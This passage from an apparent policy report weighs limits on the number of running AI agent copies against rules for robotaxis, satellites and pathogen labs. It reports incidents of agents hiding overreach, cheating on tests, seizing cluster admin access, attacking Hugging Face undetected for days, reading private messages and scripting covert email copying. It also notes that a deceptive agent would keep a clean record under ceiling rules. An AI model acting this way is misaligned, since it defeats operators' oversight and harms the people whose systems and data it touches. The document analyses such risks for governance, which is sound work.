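The most worrying possibility in the earlier section on copies outside the operator's control was a secret group of copies running on the AI company's own machines. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covers agents that AI companies use internally. *Топ-5 киберугроз*, an article in the Russian business magazine Эксперт, says that METR studied how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI worked in February and March. In METR's own tests on its longest tasks, at least 16% of the passing solutions turned out to be cheating.

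The magazine also reports that METR examined 44 cases of agents doing something their users did not want. In 25 of them (57%), the agent both exceeded its authority and concealed it. Because all 44 were cases in which something had already gone wrong, this percentage can't be used to estimate how often agents conceal things across all their runs.

The July events at OpenAI give more direct evidence about a rogue deployment. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a cluster that OpenAI rented from a cloud provider. Responders then shut down six sets of software containers that the agents had created and removed 22 administrator accounts. With this access, the agents could have started their own programs and kept some running for a time. OpenAI doesn't report that any agent used the access to run more copies of a model. Doing so would also have required the model's weights and suitable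 chips.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks this already counts as losing control. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, he says that the agents took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. It is less clear whether this meets the definition used so far, which requires that operators cannot stop or correct the system. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation within six hours of the alert on 19 July. But for the eleven days before that, it didn't know there was anything to stop, so its ability to shut the agents down was of little use.

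### Incidents in ordinary use

Most published cases come from tests in which developers had turned off safeguards, so they are limited evidence of how agents behave in everyday work. Anthropic's monitor recorded about one blocked decision per thousand copy-hours among the company's own research agents, which is one of the few rates available for ordinary use. A blocked decision may be only a careless command.

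Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports figures from NewCore, an agent-security company. Two of xAI's Grok Bot agents tried 31 times in five days to reach apps on NewCore employees' accounts, and failed every time. One agent's owner had told it four times not to act on its own. If both agents ran all day, each made an attempt about every eight hours, more than 100 times as often as Anthropic's monitor blocked a decision. But NewCore published the case because the agents misbehaved, so their rate is probably far above average.

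Meta's agent Muse read an employee's private messages without permission. Reuters reportedly found more than 24 posts inside the company about things Muse had done unprompted. Meta calls these "isolated incidents". Whether that's fair depends on how many employees were using Muse. If each post came from a different user, 24 posts would represent 2.4% of 1,000 users but only about 0.05% of 50,000.

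The largest incident count has the same problem, because the number of copy-hours behind it is unknown. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September. Anthropic's internal research agents ran for roughly 22 million copy-hours in August. Thirty thousand incidents in that much running time would be one every 730 copy-hours. If the true running time were 100 times larger, it would be one every 73,000 copy-hours, or about eight years of running time for one copy. Some of the incidents may also turn out to be false alarms.

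Hindustan Times reports that an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions. If so, every copy of the model has the same fault, even if only one has shown it.

### From a case to a rate

A case report can show that a behavior is possible. The events of July showed that agents in separate sandboxes can find each other and that a group of them can attack an outside company. To set a limit on the number of copies, however, a regulator needs to know how often copies do such things, and estimates of that frequency vary widely even for the best-documented case.

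The table shows what the risk of each kind of event would be for 100 agents in a similar evaluation, assuming that OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and that each kind of event affected agents independently.

| What counts as a failure | Number in July | Rate per agent | Chance of at least one among 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent used the main board | 1,200 | 6% | 99.8% |
| An agent joined the attack | 700 | 3.5% | 97% |
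| An agent started one of the two best-known boards | 2 | 0.01% | 1% |
| A group attacked Hugging Face | 1 | 0.005% | 0.5% |

The 97% is certainly too high as an estimate of how often agents start something like this. Agents joined the attack because other agents had prepared it, so the 700 were not separate failures. The 1% is a better estimate, but it may be too low, because agents that might have started their own board had no need to once a busy one existed.

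The 0.5% figure for the event people most want to prevent is based on one occurrence. One event in 20,000 runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 3,600 to 1 in 800,000, a more than 200-fold range. If OpenAI launched 90,000 agents rather than 20,000, all the rates would be 4.5 times lower.

OpenAI could remove that last uncertainty by publishing the figures it withheld. Citing its intellectual property, it left out some of the figures on how many agents it launched and what budgets they had. AISI published both the number of runs that went wrong and the total, 10 out of 122, so readers can calculate a rate for each model from its small test but not from the much larger attack on Hugging Face.

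Publishing totals for known incidents would still leave out evaluations in which nothing happened. If ten other companies had each run 20,000 similar agents without trouble, the estimated rate of group attacks would be 11 times lower. But the Indian cases show that victims can miss an intrusion completely, so some evaluations that seemed uneventful may have included undetected intrusions. A useful record would list every large evaluation, whether or not anyone noticed a problem, with the number of agents, their total running time and which of them shared a service.

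## Limits on numbers in other fields: driverless cars, satellites and pathogen laboratories

Some regulators already collect the kind of record that is missing for AI agents, and a few have limited how many units of a risky technology one company may run. California reduced the size of a driverless car fleet in 2023, and the US satellite regulator can halt a company's launches if too many of its satellites fail. The argument for having fewer laboratories that study dangerous viruses uses the same formula as the argument for running fewer AI copies.

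### Halving Cruise's fleet

In August 2023 California's utilities commission allowed Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, to operate throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, on 17 August, a driverless Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which has separate powers over driverless cars, then asked the company to halve its fleet. According to Transport Topics' *Cruise to Cut San Francisco Fleet in Half After Crashes*, Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet* quotes the DMV as saying the cut should last until it finished investigating and Cruise took corrective action.

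On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, effective immediately and with no end date (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Within three days Cruise had stopped its driverless cars everywhere to "earn public trust" (Hull and Welch, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*, 2023).

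Halving the fleet was probably too small a cut to prevent an accident like this. Suppose one happens on average every 100,000 hours of driving, a rate invented for illustration, and that day and night last 12 hours each. In the 44 days from 19 August to 2 October, the full fleet would have driven about 211,000 hours and the halved fleet about 106,000. The chance of at least one such accident would have been 88% with the full fleet and 65% with the halved fleet.

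The cut did provide six weeks, but the DMV was using them to investigate earlier crashes, and apparently no one planned to check what a car does when a person is trapped underneath it. Halving a fleet also makes most sense if the cars fail independently. If they all run software with the same fault, it is better to stop every car until engineers have fixed it, which is roughly what happened in October.

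The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) says the city had asked the utilities commission to make driverless car companies meet safety requirements before they could expand. The commission had not capped the number of cars they could run.

### The federal ceiling of 2,500 cars

US safety standards were written for cars with drivers, so they require things like mirrors and brakes that a person can operate. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can exempt a manufacturer from some of them for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. The manufacturer must show that its vehicles are as safe as ones that comply and that the exemption is in the public interest. Exemptions last two or three years, according to NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* (2026), so one exemption could cover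 at most 7,500 vehicles.

This limit covers only driverless cars that break the standards, though it is often described as a limit on driverless cars in general. Claims Journal's *US Agency Streamlining Self-Driving Car Exemption Reviews* (2025) reports that a fully self-driving car with the required human controls needs no approval from NHTSA. Under this rule, a company can therefore put any number of driverless cars on the road by fitting them with steering wheels that nobody uses. Developers could avoid a copy limit that applied only to agents working without human approval in the same way, by adding an approval button that staff press without reading what they are approving.

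A fleet of 2,500 is large enough to reveal common faults but too small to show quickly whether the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. If each car drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 125 million miles. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would cause an average of about 1.5 deaths a year, with a 22% chance of causing none in a given year.

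It is hard to say whether the ceiling has held back safer vehicles, because slow reviews delayed petitions before the ceiling could matter. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA had spent years considering several petitions without acting on them. The ceiling may start to matter now. PolicyRisk's *Self-Driving Cars Get Special Pass from Safety Rules* (2026) describes a request from the robotaxi company Zoox for exactly the maximum, 2,500 vehicles in each of two years. If Zoox's vehicles turn out to be safer than human drivers, the ceiling will lead to avoidable deaths. The same limit applies to every manufacturer, even one with ten years of safe driving.

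In June 2026 the ceiling was still 2,500, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that NHTSA has since loosened the rules on which vehicles qualify and simplified the application. The agency is also rewriting the standards themselves, and says that individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" once it has done so. The ceiling would then apply to hardly any driverless cars, even if Congress didn't repeal it.

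### Counting failed satellites

SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites in the United States, to approve 29,988 satellites for its second-generation Starlink network. In *Space Exploration Holdings, LLC, Request for Orbital Deployment and Operating Authority* (2022), the FCC approved 7,500, partly so that it could watch how they performed before deciding on the rest.

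The FCC also added a condition about failed satellites. A satellite that can still steer can dodge other objects, and the FCC's rules treat its collision risk as zero, but one that has lost control stays dangerous until it falls out of orbit. SpaceX has to estimate how many years each failed satellite will remain in orbit and add these years together, leaving out working satellites. If the total goes above 100 "object years", SpaceX must stop launching.

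The following example uses invented failures. The five-year duration at 530 km fits the FCC's remark that the limit corresponds to roughly twenty or more failures at about that height. The other two durations are guesses.

| Altitude | Failed satellites | Years each stays in orbit | Object-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 km | 12 | 5 | 60 |
| 480 km | 12 | 3 | 36 |
| 350 km | 40 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Total | 64 | | 100 |

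SpaceX could keep launching with this record, but one more failure at any altitude would require it to stop. The 40 failures at 350 km together use less of the allowance than one at 530 km, so the company can have more failures if each one lasts less time, for instance because its satellites fly lower.

The limit also gets stricter as the fleet grows. The FCC's *Authorization and Order* (January 2026) raised the number of satellites to 15,000 but left the limit at 100 object-years. If each failed satellite stays in orbit for five years, the limit allows 20 failures, which is 0.27% of the original fleet but 0.13% of the new one. However, SpaceX is lowering its satellites from around 530 km to around 480 km. If that halved the time a failed satellite stays in orbit, the limit would allow 40 failures, or 0.27% of the new fleet.

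The idea came from LeoLabs, a company that tracks objects in orbit. SpaceX objected that it was new and untested and that the formula was arbitrary. The FCC agreed that it was untested, but answered that nobody had ever launched satellites on this scale either. By 2025 SpaceX had supported imposing the condition on other operators, while two competitors, Amazon's Kuiper and Telesat, had asked the FCC to drop it. Most of Kuiper's satellites are meant to fly at 590 to 630 km, where failed ones stay up longer, so Kuiper would probably use up 100 object-years faster.

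The FCC kept the condition and said SpaceX was "far below" the limit. SpaceX had reported two such failures in its first year with the new satellites, or about ten object-years at five years each. It had also found 20 faulty satellites in tests at low altitude, where they fall out of orbit within days, and never raised them to their working height. SpaceX (2026) says in its July report to the commission that it brings down many satellites that might never have failed to avoid the few that would. It's unclear how much of this caution is due to the limit, and the FCC has never had to enforce it because nobody has reached 100 object-years.

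A similar rule for AI would count the hours that copies spend out of control. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would have used up 100 such hours in about nine minutes if they had all been active at once. But OpenAI didn't notice for eleven days, and a developer can't report hours it doesn't know about. Outsiders can track a dead satellite by radar even if its owner doesn't admit losing it. They can also predict fairly well when it will come down, but nobody could predict when an agent that had escaped with its weights would stop running. The FCC's rule also stops only new launches, and refusing to start new copies of an AI would not be enough if the remaining copies had the same fault.

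### The chance of a laboratory escape

In 2012 Lynn Klotz, a scientist who works on biological arms control, and the science writer Edward Sylvester estimated how soon a potential pandemic pathogen might escape from a laboratory. They took 42 laboratories and gave each a 0.3% chance of an escape per year. Treating the laboratories as independent, the chance of at least one escape in 12.8 years is:

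1 − (1 − 0.003)^(42 × 12.8) ≈ 80%

Klotz gives that figure in *Managing Risks That Endanger Health*. The same inputs give 50% in five and a half years. Undark reports this as his more conservative estimate and adds that Klotz now considers these results out of date.

The number of laboratories is uncertain. *Minimum Estimate of Number of Labs Influenza PPP Research Enterprise* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2019) found 14 laboratories doing such work on influenza by searching scientific abstracts, a method that finds only laboratories that publish. With 14 laboratories instead of 42, and the same 0.3%, it would take about 38 years to reach an 80% chance of an escape.

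Most of the debate has been about the chance of an escape from each laboratory. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who had made bird flu transmissible between mammals, calculated a much lower risk for his own laboratory. *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape* (Klotz, 2015) compares what the different rates would mean for one laboratory and for 30. The last column of this table shows how many laboratories each rate would allow if their combined risk over ten years had to stay below 1%.

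| Source of the rate | Chance of escape per laboratory per year | At least one escape from 30 laboratories in ten years | Laboratories allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government data | 0.2% | 45% | 0 |
| A tenth of that | 0.02% | 5.8% | 5 |
| Fouchier's analysis | 0.0001% | 0.03% | about 1,000 |

People who accept the same formula can still disagree about whether to allow no laboratories or a thousand, even though they can consult records of past laboratory accidents. A regulator setting a copy limit would have less evidence, so the range of defensible limits could be even wider.

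Part of the gap comes from what counts as a failure. Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani, epidemiologists at Harvard and Yale, calculated that ten American laboratories doing such work for ten years would have a nearly 20% chance of at least one infection, according to Kazinform's *Virus experiments risk unleashing global pandemic, study warns*. That is about 0.2% per laboratory per year, the same as the top row of the table, but it is the chance of an infection rather than an escape. If one infection in ten led to an escape, the middle row would apply.

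Fouchier also complained, in a reply that Klotz quotes in NIH's *Combined Public Comments May 2015* (2015), that Klotz's calculation had his laboratory running these studies for a million years. The complaint is fair for laboratories, since even 30 of them would need more than 33,000 years to reach a million laboratory-years, but a million AI copies would reach a million copy-years in one year.

Klotz (2015) writes in *Danger of Potential-Pandemic-Pathogen Research Enterprises* that the US government, fearing an escape, withheld funding for this research while it deliberated. That could not stop laboratories with other funding. By 2019, at least 14 laboratories were doing this work, mostly in Asia, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (2019).

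### How AI copies compare

| | Can the units be counted? | Do they fail independently? | Can a failed unit multiply? | Is one failure survivable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | Yes, on the street | Partly, but a fleet shares software | No | Yes, for society |
| Satellites | Yes, by radar | Partly, but they share a design | Yes, if a collision scatters debris | Usually |
| Pathogen laboratories | Roughly, from publications | Mostly | Yes, because a virus spreads | Perhaps not |
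| AI copies | By the developer, but hardly by outsiders | Only partly, with identical weights | Yes, with the weights and enough hardware | Depends on the failure |

Of the three fields, only driverless cars and satellites have numerical limits, and in both people can usually recover from a failure and learn from it. Debate about pathogen laboratories, where a single escape could start a pandemic, has been more about whether anyone should do the work at all. Copies of an AI agent share faults as cars do, but an escaped copy could spread as a virus does. A limit like Cruise's would suit an agent whose worst likely failure is a data breach, but it would be a poor safeguard against one that could survive and multiply on its own, because lowering the number of permitted copies would not affect those that had escaped.

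Copies of an AI agent can also be added much more quickly than driverless cars, satellites or pathogen laboratories. SpaceX reports to the FCC every six months, which is often enough for a satellite fleet that grows one launch at a time. An AI developer can go from 100 copies to 10,000 and back within an afternoon, so an inspector would need a continuous count.

### Raising the ceiling as experience builds up

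The FCC's most useful practice to borrow is probably approving satellites in batches. After about three years of operation, it reviewed how SpaceX's first batch had performed and doubled the company's allowance. A regulator could approve AI copies in the same way, but use a formula instead of judgement to decide each increase.

Suppose a model has run for E copy-years without a failure. By the earlier testing calculation, a regulator can be 95% confident that the yearly chance of failure per copy is below about 3/E. If the regulator is willing to accept m failures a year on average, the ceiling is:

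N = m × E / 3

As copies run without trouble, E grows and the ceiling rises with it. If the developer always runs as many copies as the ceiling allows, the ceiling grows at a rate of m/3 a year. For a minor failure that is tolerable three times a year, the ceiling doubles about every eight months. For a disaster that must have no more than a 1% chance in any year, doubling takes about 208 years.

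So a ceiling can rise at a practical speed only if it is tied to fairly minor failures. The FCC does this by counting satellites that can no longer be controlled, nearly all of which come down without hitting anything. For AI agents, the equivalent might be actions outside the permitted scope, like those in AISI's tests. This works as long as agents that are likely to do something disastrous also have more minor failures. But an agent that hid its intentions would have an excellent record, so its ceiling would be raised.

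The regulator would also have to decide which hours count. Ten thousand copies answering routine customer questions would quickly build up a clean record, but that record would be weak evidence about how the same agent behaves when asked to hack something. It would also be weak evidence about a new version of the model. When the FCC approved SpaceX's second batch, it noted that the upgraded satellites had not yet flown, and relied on the record of the older ones. That may be reasonable for satellites, but it would be riskier for AI, since OpenAI found that serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during a single training run. Making each new model start again from a low limit would be safer, though developers release new models so often that some would be replaced before their limits had risen far.

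## Compute and deployment limits proposed for AI, converted into copies

The best-known proposals for limiting AI would limit computation, whereas California counted Cruise's cars and the FCC counts dead satellites. Comparing these proposals with a copy limit requires working out how many copies each would allow.

The earlier example model, with 100 billion active parameters, needs 10¹³ operations a second per copy. An H100 chip can do almost 10¹⁵, so it runs about 20 copies if it reaches 20% of that speed. This estimate is generous, since NVIDIA measured only 1.4 agents per chip on the similar H200. The conversions below could therefore be more than ten times too high for some agents.

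### Thresholds on training

Existing law mostly concerns how developers train a model. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that the European Union and the United States both set thresholds for training computation above which a developer has to report, test its model's abilities and monitor incidents. The US set its threshold in a 2023 order, which it has since rescinded. A model crosses such a threshold once, regardless of whether its developer then runs one copy or ten million.

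The EU's AI Act comes a little closer to counting deployment. As adopted in 2024, it lets the European Commission consider how many users a model has when deciding whether it poses "systemic risk". It also presumes that a model has a large effect on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. But the number of users is a poor measure of the number of copies, because one business can run 1,000 agents overnight while another asks one question a day. If the Commission designates a model, its provider takes on extra duties, but the Act doesn't cap the model's use.

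*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* presents an early treaty proposal, a 2023 draft co-written by Andrea Miotti. It describes the draft's main provision as a ban on developing AI systems above a worldwide limit on computation, which also would not limit copies of a model that already exists.

Training thresholds also miss improvements that come from running a model for longer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, describes a shift in spending from training models to running them, and expects it to change AI governance a lot, in ways that depend on whether the extra computation goes to outside users or back into training inside the lab. If it goes to outside users, a model just below a threshold might match one above it by thinking longer about each answer. But if each copy followed ten lines of reasoning at once, the same chips could run only a tenth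 as many copies.

### A speed limit on connected systems

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, proposes limits on running AI models as well as training them. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, would cap the total computation that goes into any model output at 10²⁷ operations and the speed at which any model runs at 10²⁰ operations a second. Governments could adjust both limits later.

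If each copy uses 10¹³ operations a second, the speed limit allows 10 million copies when regulators count the operations actually performed. If they count the chips' peak speed instead, and the chips run at 20% of that speed, the limit allows about 100,000 H100s, enough to run 2 million copies.

The essay's *Appendixes* define the speed using a "compute causal graph", which contains every computation that could have changed a given output. Copies that exchange messages are in each other's graphs, so their speeds add up. A copy that no other copy can influence counts alone and uses only a ten-millionth of the allowance. Read literally, the rule permits any number of isolated copies, but only a few million that can communicate with each other.

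If one copy could physically affect another, developers would have to give a clear reason for treating them as isolated. OpenAI could not have given such a reason for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents shared an internal service. The rule would therefore reward companies that isolate their agents properly, at least if they run enough agents to come near the limit.

The appendixes are not entirely consistent about this, however. They suggest using the speed of the whole computing cluster as an approximation, which would add together isolated copies that share a building. They also ban "any model" that exceeds the limit, which a regulator could take to mean all copies of the model everywhere. On that reading, the limit would already matter. OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so it could have used only about 6% of its chips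 for any one model.

Ordinary chatbot use would probably fit within Aguirre's limit even then. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) estimates that a company like OpenAI needs around 10²⁷ operations a year to answer 2.5 billion prompts a day. That averages about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, a third of the limit. But the estimate is based on 750 tokens for each prompt and answer combined, and an agent can use that many in 15 seconds.

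The other limit, 10²⁷ operations per output, works like a limit on copy-hours, because it covers all the earlier computation that led to the output. If training has used half of the allowance, the other half is enough for about 14 billion copy-hours, which 2 million connected copies would use up in nine and a half months. The count stops wherever a person has made a significant change to the input. A company could therefore run a group of agents indefinitely by having people occasionally rewrite their instructions, and regulators would have to decide how much rewriting is significant.

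Aguirre relies heavily on chipmakers for enforcement. Any cluster able to do 10¹⁸ operations a second, enough for about 20,000 copies, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The United States would begin by executive order or through an existing agency. Later, an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee both training and running.

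Two million connected copies is far too many under the probability argument, because even 100 copies carried a 1% yearly risk in its main example. Aguirre chose the limit for a different purpose, to prevent a single system's runaway growth into superintelligence.

### Small clusters outside inspected data centres

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much lower ceiling, but only for hardware that nobody inspects. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt that might last decades. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require owners to keep AI chips in declared, monitored facilities. Outside those facilities, nobody could have a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about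 $500,000 in 2025.

Sixteen H100s could run about 1,600 copies with the chips at full speed, or 320 with the chips at 20% of it. The draft also limits a cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes, which may be the tighter restriction. If the weights take up 600 gigabytes and each copy's record takes 5, there is room for only 136 copies. The memory limit is meant to prevent secret training spread over many sites, but it also has an advantage for limiting copies, because only smaller models or shorter records would make room for more of them, and faster chips would not.

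Companies may keep running existing models inside declared facilities, and the draft doesn't limit the number of copies. Its governing council may cap how many chips the world makes each year. Inspectors may also slow the chips down, or have them turned off if they can't verify how the chips are being used. The draft uses these powers to stop people from training new models, but a later agreement could use them to limit copies.

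The draft doesn't limit the number of small clusters either. A thousand of them, each at the ceiling, could run 320,000 copies. Clusters count as one if they are joined by a link faster than 25 gigabits a second, or if they are networked to perform work together. The speed test makes sense for training, which moves enormous amounts of data between chips, but agents need to exchange very little. A copy that shared every word it wrote would send less than 2,000 bits a second, so millions could communicate over a link below the 25-gigabit threshold. The second test would cover those clusters, but only if inspectors could tell that they were working together.

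Scher and colleagues concentrate on training because they think it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one isn't doing something dangerous. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. A year later, about 30,000 of Anthropic's agents were doing research and engineering, which makes that judgment look less safe. The draft says that once a model can do great harm by running, governments will have to control how models are run too, and that this will be more invasive. A version written today might well need a copy limit inside the declared facilities.

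### A minimum share for customers

*How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, would deliberately increase the number of deployed copies. It suggests that the US government require AI companies to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers. They would have to spend another 25% on safety research and publish the results and most of the code. That leaves 5% for building more capable models. Raising the customers' minimum to 100% would more or less stop development.

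This example uses invented starting figures to illustrate how a 70% minimum could affect the number of copies. A company has enough chips to run a million copies. It uses 40% of them for customers and 60% for research. Half of the research share runs agents, and the other half trains and tests models.

| | Before the minimum | With the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Copies serving customers | 400,000 | 700,000 |
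| Copies doing research inside the company | 300,000 | 150,000 |
| Total | 700,000 | 850,000 |

The total number of running copies rises by 21%, because chips that previously trained models now run agents. If every copy is equally likely to get out of control, the policy makes a failure more likely. It reduces the expected number of failures only if a research copy is more than twice as likely to get out of control as a customer's copy.

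The AI Futures Project thinks the main danger is inside the companies. It fears that agents will take over AI research and quickly produce much more capable successors, and that they could sabotage this work or train the next model to serve their own ends. Slowing the research gives people more time to make the agents safe. The companies can also keep earning money by selling the freed-up computing power to customers, which should make the rule easier to accept.

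Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, gives a further reason in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He thinks it is bad for a company or government to have far better AI than the public, and he would rather AI companies automated other people's jobs before their own. He doesn't want a few chief executives, or one president, to control "giant armies of supergeniuses". A strict copy limit could easily produce the gap he wants to avoid, because a company with only 1,000 copies would probably keep many for itself.

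Some evidence suggests that research copies are riskier than customers' copies. The attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own evaluations, and copies inside a company are closer to the weights and the training code. But OpenAI had turned off safeguards for those evaluations, so they may not be typical of research use. Customers' copies also interact with far more strangers, some of whom want them to do harm. Nobody has measured whether a research copy is more than twice as risky as a customer's copy.

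A company could have trouble obeying both a copy limit and a minimum share of computing power for customers. If the company in the example could run only 100,000 copies, customers would get 10% of its computing power instead of 70%. It could reach 70% by giving each copy seven times as much computation, but a copy that works seven times as fast has seven times as many chances to do something wrong in an hour. It would be better to apply the copy limit only to the newest agent and let companies reach 70% by serving older models.

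The AI Futures Project's alternative already divides models by age. Companies could use an AI for AI research only after a set period, such as nine months, had passed since it finished training. They could therefore run no copies of their newest model for AI research. Customers could still run any number of copies, so the public would get each model before the company's own researchers did. Auditors would have to recognise AI research, and the project admits that this would take some practice.

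Its preferred long-run policy is a limit on risk itself. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The government could require that chance to stay below, for example, 1% a month. If each copy had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of getting out of control, and every such case were catastrophic, this limit would allow about 1,200 copies. If only one case in a thousand were catastrophic, it would allow about 1.2 million. Assessors could therefore derive a copy limit from a risk limit if they knew both probabilities, but nobody does.

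This policy works much better than the minimum shares when a company catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself. Under the project's proposal, the company should withdraw the model until it has a fix. Withdrawing it lowers the estimated risk, so a risk limit rewards the decision. A 70% minimum gives no such reward, and would even give a company without a good older model to offer instead a reason to keep serving the bad one. However, risk estimates are matters of judgement, which companies can lobby over and a hostile government can abuse, while a percentage of chips is harder to argue about.

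### Plan A's five billion chips

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Under a passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, the production of computing power and robots could grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the United States would be limited to 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100s, with tradable permits. Rodriguez and Cox give a lower figure of one doubling a year, though they may mean the growth of the economy.

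Five billion H100s could run about 100 billion copies, or nearly 300 for every American. At the lower rate of 1.4 agents per H200 that NVIDIA measured, the same number of chips could run 7 billion. Plan A would slow AI progress and pause it in the mid-2030s, at about the level of top human experts, but would let the number of copies grow enormously. Many of these copies would therefore be very capable.

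One commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* objects that people will lose control of millions of highly intelligent agents no matter how strict the rules are. The paper replies that regulated AI research would be fully transparent, and that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading labs had before the deal. It estimates a chance of around 10% that such a project would reach the level of top experts undetected before 2040.

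That addresses who might build superintelligence, but not whether the legal copies might combine against their operators, which seems to be the commenter's worry. A thirtieth of OpenAI's hardware at the end of 2025 would also be about 57,000 H100s, enough to run more than a million copies.

Kokotajlo worries that if the deal collapsed, all this hardware would make a race to superintelligence much faster. He wants the data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if it breaks down. That would also remove most of the copies, unless the agents had already gained enough influence to prevent it.

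Governments might also require more permits for riskier copies. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, suggests weighting permits for computing power by risk to give developers a financial reason to work more safely. For instance, a regulator could require twice as many permits for copies that can message one another. This would discourage large connected groups, but it would not guarantee that any particular group stayed small.

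### What inspectors could find out

A copy limit between rivals is useful only if each can check how many copies the other is running. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that inspectors can already verify, or soon will be able to, how much computing power someone has, roughly where it is, and how much of it goes to training or running models. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also says that many agreements could be verified without speculative advances in technology, though some would need major investment in new equipment.

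The first step is to find the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate how hard it would be to locate data centres of different sizes. The middle column of this table gives each size as a number of copies, at 20 per chip.

| H100s or equivalent | Copies | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 million | Easy, from its size and power use |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | Probably also easy |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | Unclear |
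| Fewer than 100 | Fewer than 2,000 | Possibly quite difficult |

Intelligence agencies could enforce a limit in the hundreds of thousands of copies fairly well, but enforcing a limit of a few hundred would depend on sales records, whistleblowers and the police. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that their owners could declare. If the world's hardware can run between 14 million and 570 million copies, the remaining 1% could run 140,000 to 5.7 million.

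Home computers could eventually add to this. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says Plan A wouldn't restrict them unless production looked likely to reach about twice its current level. Governments might then limit sales through permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so they can't train AI. A redesigned chip might still run copies, so redesigning chips would protect against secret training much better than against escaped agents.

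Inspectors who have found a data centre can estimate only a rough upper limit on copies from its chips, because the number depends heavily on the model. For a better estimate, they could ask the owner to declare every job, then rerun a sample to check that the outputs match. But this only confirms that the declared copies are real. An owner who declares 60 copies on a server with room for 80 could be hiding up to 20 in the supposedly unused memory. To detect them, inspectors would also have to measure the server's power and memory use and compare it with what 60 copies should need.

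Some of the best tools for verifying other agreements don't help verify a limit on copies. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors can prevent training by allowing only slow cables. But a data centre with slow cables can still run as many copies as its chips will hold. The "inference-only" equipment that the AI Futures Project wants companies to develop would also prevent training without limiting copies, since data centres could use it only to run models.

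Meters built into the chips would be more useful. Aguirre describes chips that perform a licensed amount of work, measured in time, operations or possibly tokens, and then stop until they get new permission. A regulator who wanted to allow 100,000 copy-hours a day could license 3.6 × 10²¹ operations a day. If the company switched to a model half the size, the same licence would cover 200,000 copy-hours, so each model would need its own licence. Aguirre's chips could also block connections to chips not on an approved list, which would limit the size of fast-connected clusters.

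Researchers disagree about how soon this could work. Aguirre thinks the relevant chips already have what a first version needs. Scher and colleagues expect owners to find ways round today's security features, and cite an estimate that good ones would take two to five years to develop. They would keep inspectors on site until then. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and funding more research, which suggests that the technology still needs a lot of work.

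A simpler option within one country is the AI Futures Project's proposal to put auditors inside AI companies with the access of a privileged employee. An auditor could read the number of open sessions from the company's systems and compare it with the power bill in case agents had falsified the count. This is probably the only way a government could start enforcing a limit on running copies within months.

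### Why a fixed ceiling loosens

A fixed ceiling on computation allows more copies as technology improves. About 100,000 H200 chips would together reach the speed limit Aguirre proposes, and at 1.4 agents each they could run 140,000 copies. The newer GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast at 16-bit precision, so the same ceiling would allow 40,000 of them. But NVIDIA measured 57.5 agents on each GB300, so those chips could run 2.3 million copies, about 16 times as many as the H200s.

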